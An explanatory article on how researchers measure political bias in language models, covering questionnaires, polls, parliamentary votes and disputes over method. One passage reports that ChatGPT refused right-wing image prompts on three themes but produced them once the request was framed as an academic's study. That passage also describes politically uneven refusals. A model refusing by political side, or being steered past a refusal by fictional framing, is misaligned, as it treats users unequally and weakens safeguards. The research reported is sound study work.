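# How researchers measure political bias in language models, and the disputes over method

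## What is being measured, and how a model is made to answer

A language model is politically biased if its answers tend to favour one political side. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on such models. Within weeks of the launch, researchers were giving it questionnaires that people use to find out where they stand politically, and scoring its replies as they would a person's. Whether the score means the same thing for a program has been in dispute ever since.

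The question has become more pressing as the number of users has grown. OpenAI said in 2026 that its models reached more than one billion active users, according to CTV News, and the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of political information. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) say that biased models could affect elections in the same ways as slanted news media. In AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry that a chatbot could lead millions of people to believe that certain opinions are off limits, or that the slant of its everyday answers could nudge them towards one worldview. Both worries concern conversation, which is quite different from filling in a questionnaire.

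### Base models and human-feedback tuning

Developers make a chatbot in stages, and its politics depend on the stage. They begin with a base model, which learns only to predict text, most of it from the internet. If a base model receives a survey question, it continues the text as similar pages do, which might mean adding an answer, the next question, or an argument from a comments section. Developers then use human-feedback tuning, further training that rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes this procedure for one OpenAI model, for which Scale supplied the ratings. People compare outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and OpenAI adjusts the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

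Many people therefore shape a tuned model's reply. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) names the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback and the model's designers. Tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, according to an OpenAI researcher cited in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, yet it determines how the finished product handles a question about tax or abortion by default. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that these defaults are what could make a question about a model's politics meaningful. A base model can continue a socialist's blog or a libertarian's, so it resembles a cast of characters more than a single person with views, whereas a tuned model has default positions that a test could in principle find.

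The tuned model text-davinci-003 recurs in the early literature. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022 and withdrew it on 4 January 2024, following the schedule in its *GPT-4 API general availability*, so outside researchers can no longer rerun the early tests on it. Santurkar and colleagues tested it along with eight other models. Motoki and colleagues used it as a stand-in for ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it was an older model that ChatGPT did not use.

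### The three instruments

The Political Compass Test is a web questionnaire of 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues count 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. The respondent must answer each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree"; there is no neutral option. The website turns the answers into a point on two axes. The economic axis runs from left (-10) to right (10), and the social axis from libertarian (-10) to authoritarian (10). Motoki and colleagues associate the authoritarian left with Stalin, the authoritarian right with Churchill, the libertarian left with Gandhi and the libertarian right with Hayek.

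The score is a weighted sum. For the statement "the freer the market, the freer the people", researchers who reproduce the scoring give "strongly disagree" a weight of -8 on the economic axis, "disagree" -6, "agree" 0 and "strongly agree" +2. They add up the economic weights of all the answers, divide the total by 8 and add 0.38. Switching from "agree" to "disagree" on this one statement therefore moves a respondent 0.75 points to the left.

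Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) use the test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, but they also list critics' complaints about it: an unclear scoring scheme, vaguely worded statements, a bias towards libertarian results, and a heavy focus on Western debates. For example, it is hard to know what a person accepts by agreeing that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Rejecting the statement that astrology accurately explains many things moves a respondent towards the libertarian end of the social axis, for reasons that are not obvious. Röttger and colleagues still chose the test because so many earlier studies had relied on it and because some of the alternatives looked worse, including one from a website that also offers a light-hearted personality quiz.

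Motoki and colleagues have a different defence. For each statement, they compare the model's default answer with the answers it gives when told to respond as a Democrat or a Republican, so their method only requires answers to depend on political belief. This addresses the complaint about scoring, because their main comparison does not use the weights, but it does not address the vagueness of some statements.

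A voting advice application, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat or the Dutch StemWijzer, is a website that helps citizens decide how to vote. Users respond to a few dozen policy statements written for a particular election, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their positions match the responses. When a model responds to the same statements, the site matches it with a named party. This result is easier to interpret than a coordinate, but it holds only for one country and one election. In a thesis on these websites, Bruinsma found that rewording statements from positive to negative changed both the users' answers and the party the site matched them with, and concluded that the design of such a site cannot be neutral.

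An opinion poll instead reports how a sample of the public divides on a question, with no key that marks answers as left or right. Researchers compare the model's answers with those of the public. Santurkar and colleagues prefer polls because experts choose the topics and word the questions, the options are fixed, and the answers come from large numbers of people whose party, age and religion the pollster knows. They concede that results can shift with the details of a question and that some respondents give the answer that sounds socially acceptable.

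### Neutral by what standard?

Someone who calls a model biased may mean that it sits away from the middle of an ideological scale, or that it differs from what a population thinks. People arguing about bias often switch between the two meanings.

The makers of the Political Compass chose a fixed point as its centre. Pew Research Center (2012) instead centred the scale of its party quiz on the average registered voter's score, so that zero means "like the electorate". The two kinds of centre can be far apart. If a country's citizens average +3 on the Compass's economic axis, a model that scores 0 is neutral on the test's scale but three points to the left of the public, and one that matches the public leans right on that scale. Retraining either model to satisfy critics who use one centre would give critics who use the other a reason to object.

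Researchers who compare a model's answers with a population's must also choose which population to use. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that a close match may be undesirable where a group holds racist views. They therefore offer their measure as a way to examine how models behave and warn developers against treating it as a target. Researchers must also choose whether to compare the average answer or the spread of answers. If half the public strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, a model that always gives a middling answer matches the average exactly, even though nobody in the public holds that view. For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers.

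Voting advice applications measure how closely answers match party platforms. A party's platform can differ from both the middle of a scale and the opinions of its own voters, so these applications don't fit neatly under either standard.

### Three ways to get an answer

Suppose a model, free to answer in any form, responds to "the freer the market, the freer the people" with two paragraphs. One presents economic liberty as a check on state power, and the other describes the private power and poverty that can develop in unregulated markets, without endorsing either view. The answer recorded in the data depends on how the researcher collects it.

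One method is to read the model's probabilities directly. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researcher prints the statement with four lettered options, stops just before the answer, and looks up the probability of each letter. Santurkar and colleagues ignore all other continuations and rescale the letters so that they add up to one. Some invented numbers show the effect:

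| Next piece of text | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A (strongly disagree) | 2% | 10% |
| B (disagree) | 6% | 30% |
| C (agree) | 10% | 50% |
| D (strongly agree) | 2% | 10% |
| Anything else, such as the start of an essay | 80% | ignored |

The recorded result is now 60 per cent agreement and 40 per cent disagreement, with no indication that the model would most probably have written an essay instead. Santurkar and colleagues measure refusal separately when a poll question lists it as an option, but this misses an essay on both sides because such an essay does not begin with the letter for refusal.

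The method yields a full distribution of answers from a single query, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI still listed these as missing from its interface for chat models, so researchers could not use the method on ChatGPT. For older models such as BERT, which fill gaps in a text, Feng and colleagues use a variant. The model completes the sentence "I ___ with this statement", and they compare the total probability of words like "agree" and "support" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". They count a difference of more than 0.3 as a strong opinion.

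A forced-choice prompt lists the options and tells the model to pick one. The versions that Röttger and colleagues tried range from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user will otherwise lose their job. If the model in the example complies, it prints "agree" or "disagree", and researchers record that word as its view. The 0.75 points between the two answers then depend on whatever tipped a model that would otherwise have argued both ways. Without the instruction, the essay counts as an invalid answer, because the Political Compass has no option for it. A researcher also can't safely skip the statement and add up the rest, because "agree" carries a weight of zero on all 62 statements, so a missing answer contributes exactly what agreement would.

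Some researchers defend forcing a model to take a side as a way to reveal leanings hidden by its training to be politely neutral. Röttger and colleagues object that a side taken only when forced is weak evidence about the model. Other software often has to read a model's output, so Narayanan and Kapoor guess that developers train models to keep strictly to any format a user requests, which would explain why rigid prompts work so well. If they are right, a forced "disagree" may reflect this training more than any political leaning.

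The remaining method is to let the model write freely and then classify the text. The result then depends heavily on how researchers treat mixed replies. Röttger and colleagues have another model, GPT-4, label each reply "agree", "disagree" or "neither", and the two-paragraph essay belongs under "neither". Feng and colleagues use a stance detector, a program that labels a text as agreeing or disagreeing and attaches a confidence to the label. They discard replies with a confidence below 0.9 and average the others. Suppose a model writes ten replies to the statement about free markets, of which seven argue both sides, two disagree and one agrees. With three labels, 70 per cent of the replies are recorded as "neither". The confidence filter will probably remove the seven mixed replies, so that the result leans towards disagreement on the basis of only three replies. AI as Normal Technology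 raised this possibility about the study by Feng and colleagues, but granted that most of the models in it had not been trained as assistants and would seldom have refused.

A model asked to write freely can still be pressed to take a side. Röttger and colleagues ask for a blog post or an opinion piece, but they also tell the model to take a clear stance so that they can compare the results with multiple choice. Feng and colleagues find that multiple choice gives unequivocal answers but works badly with small models such as GPT-2. Free text, they note, suits any model that can write, but the results depend more on the judgement of whoever sets the classifier's thresholds.

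### Reliability and construct validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For a language model, that could mean giving the same answer when researchers repeat a question, reorder the options, or reword the question without changing its meaning. Models choose their words partly at random, so researchers often repeat a questionnaire many times; Motoki and colleagues asked each question 100 times. Repetition averages out the randomness, but it cannot show whether a differently worded question would have produced a different answer.

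Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. A perfectly reliable test can still lack it. For example, a model with all its weights set to zero that answered "agree" to every statement on the Political Compass would land on the same spot each time, at 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social one. Anyone reading the chart would see an economic centrist with mildly authoritarian views, although the score would only reflect that the model always agrees.

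A questionnaire for people is supposed to measure views that they also hold elsewhere, for instance in the voting booth. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody has clearly defined what "opinion" means for a model. They distinguish the associations between words that a model picks up in training, the opinions it states when asked, and its behaviour in regular use, which they consider the most important. Questionnaires and polls record stated opinions. Santurkar and colleagues, who use multiple choice throughout, call it an open question whether a leaning measured this way will also appear when people use the model for something else.

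## Political questionnaires given to ChatGPT

A few weeks after ChatGPT was released, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), researchers at two German business schools, gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, the StemWijzer and the Political Compass Test. They registered their three experiments in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. *The political ideology of conversational AI* concluded that ChatGPT was pro-environmental, left-wing and libertarian, and that it would most likely have voted Green in the German and Dutch elections of 2021.

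Their abstract gives the number of political statements as 630, but the three questionnaires contain only 130: 38 German, 30 Dutch and 62 from the Political Compass. The larger figure includes repeats, because they put the German and Political Compass statements to ChatGPT six times each and the Dutch ones once (228 + 372 + 30 = 630).

### The Wahl-O-Mat scores

ChatGPT had to answer each German statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It agreed with 20, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13. The parties had given the website their positions in the same three categories. A party earns two points for each statement on which its position matches ChatGPT's, one if only one of them is neutral and none if they are opposed, so the maximum is 76. The Greens earned 55 points, or 72.4 per cent. Like the Greens, ChatGPT supported higher taxes on air travel, but unlike them it opposed a general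 speed limit on motorways and supported reserving asylum for the politically persecuted.

Hartmann and colleagues then repeated the exercise five times. They entered the same prompts again, reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated each statement, and translated everything into Spanish. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Round | Greens | Socialists | Social Democrats | Liberals | Conservatives | Nationalists |
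|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 72.4 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Same prompts again | 65.8 | 63.2 | 57.9 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 44.7 |
| Reverse order | 71.1 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| Polite wording | 78.9 | 73.7 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 31.6 |
| Negated statements | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.5 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Spanish | 71.1 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 56.6 | 39.5 |

Entering the same prompts again lowered the Greens' score by 6.6 points, more than their lead over the Socialists in the main round. The order of the left-wing parties is therefore not reliable. The gap between left and right is more reliable, since the Greens scored at least 9 points higher than the Conservatives in every round.

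Negation is the most informative of the five checks, because anyone who tends to agree with statements will look left-wing on this questionnaire. Based on the parties' published positions, a respondent who agreed with all 38 statements would match the Social Democrats at 65.8 per cent, the Greens at 63.2 per cent and the Conservatives at only 48.7 per cent. If the statements were negated and the respondent still agreed with all of them, the match with the Greens would fall to 36.8 per cent. ChatGPT's match with the Greens rose to 75.0 per cent, so a tendency to agree cannot explain its result.

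The comparison with German voters is much weaker. Hartmann and colleagues turned the agreement scores into vote shares by dividing each party's score by the sum of all six. The sum is 352.8, so the Socialists, with a score of 67.1, receive 19.0 per cent. They had actually won about 5.3 per cent of the votes cast for these six parties, and Hartmann and colleagues report the difference of 13.7 points as ChatGPT's strongest deviation from the electorate. But a respondent who agreed equally with all six parties would give each of them 16.7 per cent, which is already about 11 points above the Socialists' result. Most of the gap therefore comes from the formula. The gap is far larger for the Socialists than for the Greens (4.3 points), even though ChatGPT agreed more with the Greens, because the Socialists had won far fewer votes. Real voters also do not split their vote in proportion to agreement.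 Someone who agrees 72 per cent with one party and 67 per cent with another can vote for the first.

In the Netherlands, the green party GroenLinks came first with 47 per cent, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats with 40 per cent each. ChatGPT scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass in all six rounds. The agreement among three questionnaires with different statements and scoring is better evidence than any single score. But the questionnaires share a format, and Hartmann and colleagues themselves call for studies of real conversations.

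### ChatGPT compared with its own Democrat

Motoki and colleagues also used the Political Compass, shuffling the statements in each of their 100 rounds. They coded the answers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). For each statement, they drew 1,000 random resamples from the 100 answers and averaged them to get a bootstrapped mean. Bootstrapping hardly changes the average, but it shows how much the average might vary by chance.

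They did this for the model's default answers and for its answers under several persona prompts, then fitted a regression across the 62 statements:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer + error

With only one explanatory variable, the standardised β₁ is the correlation between the two lists of averages. It is 1 if the default answers rise and fall exactly in line with the persona's, and -1 if they do the opposite. It was 0.957 for the average Democrat, -0.118 for the average Republican (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and -0.859 for the radical Republican. Motoki and colleagues regard the sharper contrast with the radical Republican as a sign that the model understands the difference between moderate and radical positions.

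The researchers also tested whether the word "Democrat" in a prompt made the persona's answers resemble ChatGPT's default answers whatever the subject. For this placebo test, they had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions and checked them by hand. The default answers now correlated strongly with those of both personas, as they should if the earlier difference was about politics. In versions for other countries, the correlation was 0.97 with a supporter of Lula in Brazil and 0.98 with a Labour supporter in Britain.

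All these numbers compare the model with itself. Suppose it agrees with a statement by default and again when answering as a Democrat. The test records a match even if half of all real Democrats reject that statement, because no Democrat took part. A model that mostly repeated its default answers when playing a Democrat would get a correlation close to 1 whatever Democrats believed. Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, saying that if ChatGPT is bad at the persona task, it will look biased even where it isn't. He added that some politicised questions have correct answers, so agreement with one party might partly reflect accuracy.

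Motoki and colleagues rely on earlier research in which language models reproduced the answers of particular social groups, but their own test of professions gives reason to doubt that ChatGPT does this reliably. They asked the model to answer as members of various professions and compared the results with surveys and other records of each profession's politics. Businesspeople lean clearly Republican, but the model's answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to its answers as a Republican than to its answers as a Democrat. Its answers as a soldier were closer to those it gave as a Democrat, although American veterans and serving soldiers are more Republican than other adults. Motoki and colleagues count these mismatches as further evidence of a Democratic bias. The mismatches could equally be evidence that the model imitates these groups badly, which would be a reason to put less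 trust in the imitations of Democrats and Republicans on which the main result depends.

### The objections of August 2023

Soon after the study appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor criticized it in AI as Normal Technology. Their complaint about its use of text-davinci-003 was fair, since the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, had announced the study as a test of "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The choice of model may not have mattered much, though, because Colin Fraser got broadly the same answers when he tried the published prompt on ChatGPT itself.

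The prompt is a more serious problem. It contained all the statements and asked for one line on each, giving the statement, the model's own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's, with no explanation. This format left no room for a refusal, and the model never refused. The answers are also not independent, because with dozens of statements in one prompt, the model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier ones.

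Narayanan and Kapoor put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT as plain questions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no opinion or only reported someone else's, such as economists'. With GPT-4, ChatGPT declined to give an opinion on 52 statements and answered 5 directly. On the other 5, it first denied having opinions and then offered one. With GPT-3.5, the version in the free product, it declined on 33 and answered 24 directly. When told to choose from a list, both versions answered about 80 per cent of the statements. A user who simply asked would therefore have got a refusal on most of the statements for which the study recorded a leaning. GPT-4 may still have been biased in the ten answers where it did express a view, or in what it wrote on other subjects.

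Fraser's own finding was more damaging. His posts, quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, report that ChatGPT sided more often with the Democrat when the prompt named the Democrat first, and with the Republican when it named the Republican first. Overall, it agreed with the first-named party 81 per cent of the time. The 100 rounds could not have revealed this, because Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements but kept the parties in the same order. After writing its own answer, the model may have tended to repeat it for whichever party came next.

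Narayanan and Kapoor think this invalidates the study. Fraser tested ChatGPT, however, and text-davinci-003 might have been less sensitive to the order. But a correlation of 0.957 between neighbouring answers is hard to interpret until someone has swapped their order. This objection does not apply to the results of Hartmann and colleagues, because their prompts named no parties.

### The 2025 follow-up

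Motoki and colleagues do not appear to have replied to these critics directly. The closest they came was in earlier remarks to the news site Cointelegraph by co-author Victor Rangel, whom the 2023 paper lists as Victor Rodrigues. According to VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers*, Rangel acknowledged that critics might find the questions leading or blame the model's randomness. The authors did not consider the study definitive.

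Their next paper cites neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Fraser, but it changes much of what those critics had objected to. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) acknowledge that the earlier study compared a model with itself. They used a Pew Research Center quiz and compared GPT-4 with the Americans who had answered the same questions in a 2021 survey. Each persona had its own prompt, which removes the problem of party order. They collected 200 rounds and found that the averages settled after about 100. But the prompt still contained all the questions and asked for only the chosen options.

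Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer survey questions as an average American, then regressed its answers on those of left-wing Americans, meaning people who felt warmly towards Joe Biden and coldly towards Donald Trump. The coefficient was 0.752, compared with 0.447 when they used the answers of the survey's real average American instead of GPT-4's. Against right-wing Americans, the two coefficients were almost the same, at 0.056 and 0.051. They conclude that GPT-4's average American is to the left of the real one.

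The comparison has a human benchmark, but it rests on 19 answers. The standard error of 0.164 gives the model's coefficient a 95 per cent range of about 0.4 to 1.1, which includes 0.447. A steeper slope also does not necessarily mean a more left-wing position. When the public is divided, its average answer lies near the middle of the scale. A persona that always picked the majority's answer would lie near the ends, so its slope against left-wing Americans could be steeper even if it judged every majority correctly. The test also shows how well GPT-4 estimates public opinion rather than what views it gives by default.

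To get closer to ordinary use, they also had GPT-4 write short essays on the quiz's 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. A second language model scored how similar the essays were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on 4, including American military supremacy, and tied on 2. On four themes the average scores differed by no more than 0.01. Armstrong's objection applies here too, because GPT-4 itself wrote the left-wing and right-wing essays.

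The clearest asymmetry was in image generation. ChatGPT refused to produce images from a right-wing perspective on racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people, but refused no theme from a left-wing perspective. When the researchers put the request in a story about an academic studying such images, ChatGPT produced all three, and the researchers found nothing offensive in them. This evidence does not depend on a scale or a persona's score, but it covers only three themes and one version of ChatGPT.

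### Real votes in place of statements

Parliamentary voting records provide more statements than the questionnaires and let researchers compare a model with real parties instead of an invented Democrat. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They cut each motion down to the action it proposed, since the preamble often argues for it, and told the model to vote "for" or "against". For Spain they also allowed abstention.

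Chen and colleagues compared the votes in two ways. First, they counted how often each model voted with each party. Second, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on an economic left-right scale and a cultural scale from libertarian to traditionalist. They fitted a regression to predict these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes to estimate the models' positions on the same scales. The parties' votes alone accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in their ratings.

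In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with right-wing parties, especially the PVV and FvD in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. Their positions on the two scales are more moderate. On the Dutch map, the models score about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, close to the centre-left, but 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, where the progressive parties score 1 or 2. Chen and colleagues describe the models overall as centre-left and progressive. A model that voted inconsistently would also tend to land near the middle, so it is hard to tell from these coordinates whether a model is moderate or inconsistent.

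They then told the model which party a motion came from, without changing the text. If a model supports 60 motions out of 100 without a label and 45 when they supposedly come from Vox, its index for Vox is -15. Most models became less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties, and GPT-4o mini did so consistently in all three countries. Exceptions included Llama2-7B, which became more favourable to nearly every party in Spain, and Mistral-7B, which became less favourable to nearly every party in Norway. Because the motion stays the same, this test gives good evidence that the party's name itself affects the answer.

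The design addresses several of the older objections. It compares the models with actual parties, gives each motion its own prompt, and does not rely on a few dozen statements selected for the purpose. Chen and colleagues also reworded the instruction and reversed the order of the options for the Dutch and Norwegian motions. Small models changed some of their votes and the two OpenAI models changed very few, but the overall pattern held. However, the prompt still forces a choice, and the models were small or already old in 2026. The best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

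Newer models have also leaned differently on real votes than on a questionnaire. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the questionnaire of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and then 48 real Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026. On the questionnaire, eight leading models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the Social Democrats an average of 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. The size of the shift is uncertain because the questionnaire has four possible answers and the ballot has two, but Barmettler argues that this difference alone could not reverse the shift's direction.

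Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often than others, so a model that tends to reject any change will agree with them less, even if it has no right-wing bias. The opposite tendency could affect the parliamentary results, because a model that readily votes "for" will resemble whichever parties support the most motions. Chen and colleagues' agreement scores cannot separate this tendency from ideology. Their party-label test is less affected, because it compares each model's own votes on the same motion.

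## Comparison with opinion polls, and experiments on training data

Besides using parliamentary votes to compare a model with parties, researchers can use opinion polls to compare it with the public. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys held between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to trust in science. They put the questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs. They compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Catholics and people aged 65 and over.

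### Representativeness

Most of the questions have ordered answers, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues treat these as equally spaced steps and work out how far they would have to move the model's probability, on average, to turn its distribution of answers into the group's. This is the Wasserstein distance, W. With N possible answers it cannot exceed N − 1, so they define representativeness as

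average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four answers and the model puts everything on the first. To match the group, 30 per cent of the model's probability has to move one step, 20 per cent two steps and 10 per cent three. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that gave each answer 25 per cent would have a distance of only 0.5 and a score of 0.83, although it has no view on the question and the other model picked the group's favourite answer. A model can therefore score well just by spreading its answers.

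The scores by political ideology, for two base models and one tuned model, were:

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Ada is slightly closer to very conservative Americans than to liberals, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 is clearly closer to liberals. But text-davinci-003 matches even liberals less well than ada does, because it usually puts more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's distribution of answers with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 came out close to liberals and moderates, because it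 had picked up the majority view of these groups but not the disagreement within them.

Ada and text-davinci-003 differ in size as well as tuning, so they are not a before-and-after pair. Ada has 350 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and text-davinci-003 has 175 billion. Davinci, a base model the same size as text-davinci-003, was almost equally close to the very conservative and to liberals. The closest before-and-after comparison is between AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version. After tuning, the score for closeness to the very conservative fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while the score for liberals barely moved, from 0.786 to 0.788. Santurkar and colleagues describe the tuned model as similar to the base models, and it stayed closest to moderates, but this small change is in the same direction as the change between OpenAI's models.

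They also noticed that the opinions expressed by OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious people. This roughly matches the description OpenAI had published of the people who rated its earlier models. They don't claim that the raters caused the lean, because nobody outside OpenAI knew who had rated the models on sale.

Santurkar and colleagues report that all the models represent people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons poorly. The differences between groups are small and appear mostly in the base models. Ada scored 0.800 with people aged 65 and over and 0.828 with people under 30, but text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700. It also matched Mormons (0.696) slightly better than Protestants (0.694).

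Santurkar and colleagues tested whether prompts could correct such mismatches by steering the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. They stated the group in an answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biography, or in an instruction to pretend to belong to it. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers, which favours the models because a user would not know in advance which prompt works best. Most models improved a little, but by about the same amount for all groups, so the gaps between groups remained. Steered towards Democrats, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 with real Democrats, while the base model davinci scored 0.840. Motoki and colleagues had used text-davinci-003 for their persona prompts, so this is fairly direct evidence that their simulated Democrat matched real Democrats poorly, though some of the shortfall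 again arises because the model's answers vary too little.

The models' leanings also varied by subject. Santurkar and colleagues calculated how often the group a model matched best on one of 23 topics was also the group it matched best overall. The average ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, and was 58 per cent for text-davinci-003, which sided with conservatives on religion. The measure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because it counts a topic as inconsistent even when a model's best match only shifts between liberals and the very liberal. Text-davinci-003's overall scores with those two groups differ by only 0.010.

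### The objection from answer order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubt that such scores reveal much about the models. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models. The population's answers split evenly on some questions, such as a person's sex, and hardly at all on others, such as whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were spread about as evenly on one question as on another.

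The models tended to choose the option labelled "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that this was because "A" often begins an English sentence, so they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often. The small models then tended to choose "I". To remove such effects, the researchers presented each question with its options in many orders and averaged the results. The base models then gave every option nearly the same probability. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

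A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will best match whichever group is most divided. In the example above, such a model scored 0.83 with a group that splits 40/30/20/10. With a group that splits 70/20/10/0, it would score 0.63. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew questions too. Among income, ideological and religious groups, people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics have the most even answers, and these are the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to the base models. Among age and marital-status groups, the over-65s and the widowed have the least even answers. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that the base models resemble each other because they imitate similar pools of internet writers. The models' even answers are a simpler explanation, and it doesn't depend on whose opinions are in the training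 text.

Santurkar and colleagues had run their own check, shuffling the options of each question once and giving all the models the same shuffled version. Text-davinci-003 then scored 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with the very conservative, so the gap grew slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. Unlike averaging over many orders, a single shuffle does not cancel a preference for A within a question. But over 1,498 questions, A should label liberal and conservative answers about equally often, so that preference is unlikely to explain the gap.

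Shuffling does not address the other half of the objection, because a model whose answers are spread evenly still matches divided groups best. That half is convincing for the base models but much less so for text-davinci-003, whose answers to a given question are far from even. After the shuffle, text-davinci-003 was closer to people earning $100,000 or more (0.692) than to those earning under $30,000 (0.674), the opposite of what we would expect if evenness explained the match. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the liberal shift may still be an artefact of order and labels. They did not rerun OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because it would have cost too much, so their evidence comes from other models. Three of those, all large tuned versions of Meta's Llama, did not follow the evenness pattern before the averaging.

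### Retraining on partisan text

Comparison with polls can show that a model resembles a group, but not why. To investigate the cause, Feng and colleagues changed the training text. They first placed 14 existing models on the Political Compass by having BERT and similar models fill in missing words and the rest write free text. On average, the models sat about 3 points from the centre on the social axis and less than 1 on the economic axis. BERT and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the BERT family learned more from books, which tend to be more conservative than web text. The two families were also scored differently, which may explain some of the gap.

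Feng and colleagues continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, each time on one of six text collections of similar size. There was a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing collection from news sites, and the same from Reddit. The centrist Reddit collection consisted of forums that are not about politics. The researchers filtered out hateful posts because they wanted to know how ordinary partisan writing affects a model.

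Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest shift Feng and colleagues report came from left-wing Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03, on the libertarian side. Most other shifts were small. RoBERTa's average social change was 1.60 points for Reddit and 0.64 for news. Left and right shifts presumably partly cancel in these averages, because a 6-point shift in one of three collections would by itself contribute 2 points to the average. Training for longer and on more text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. Feng and colleagues also split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and in most cases the later text left the model further from the centre than the earlier text did.

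They then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false statements. The scores for hate speech, out of 100, depended somewhat on its target:

| Further training on | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
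| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

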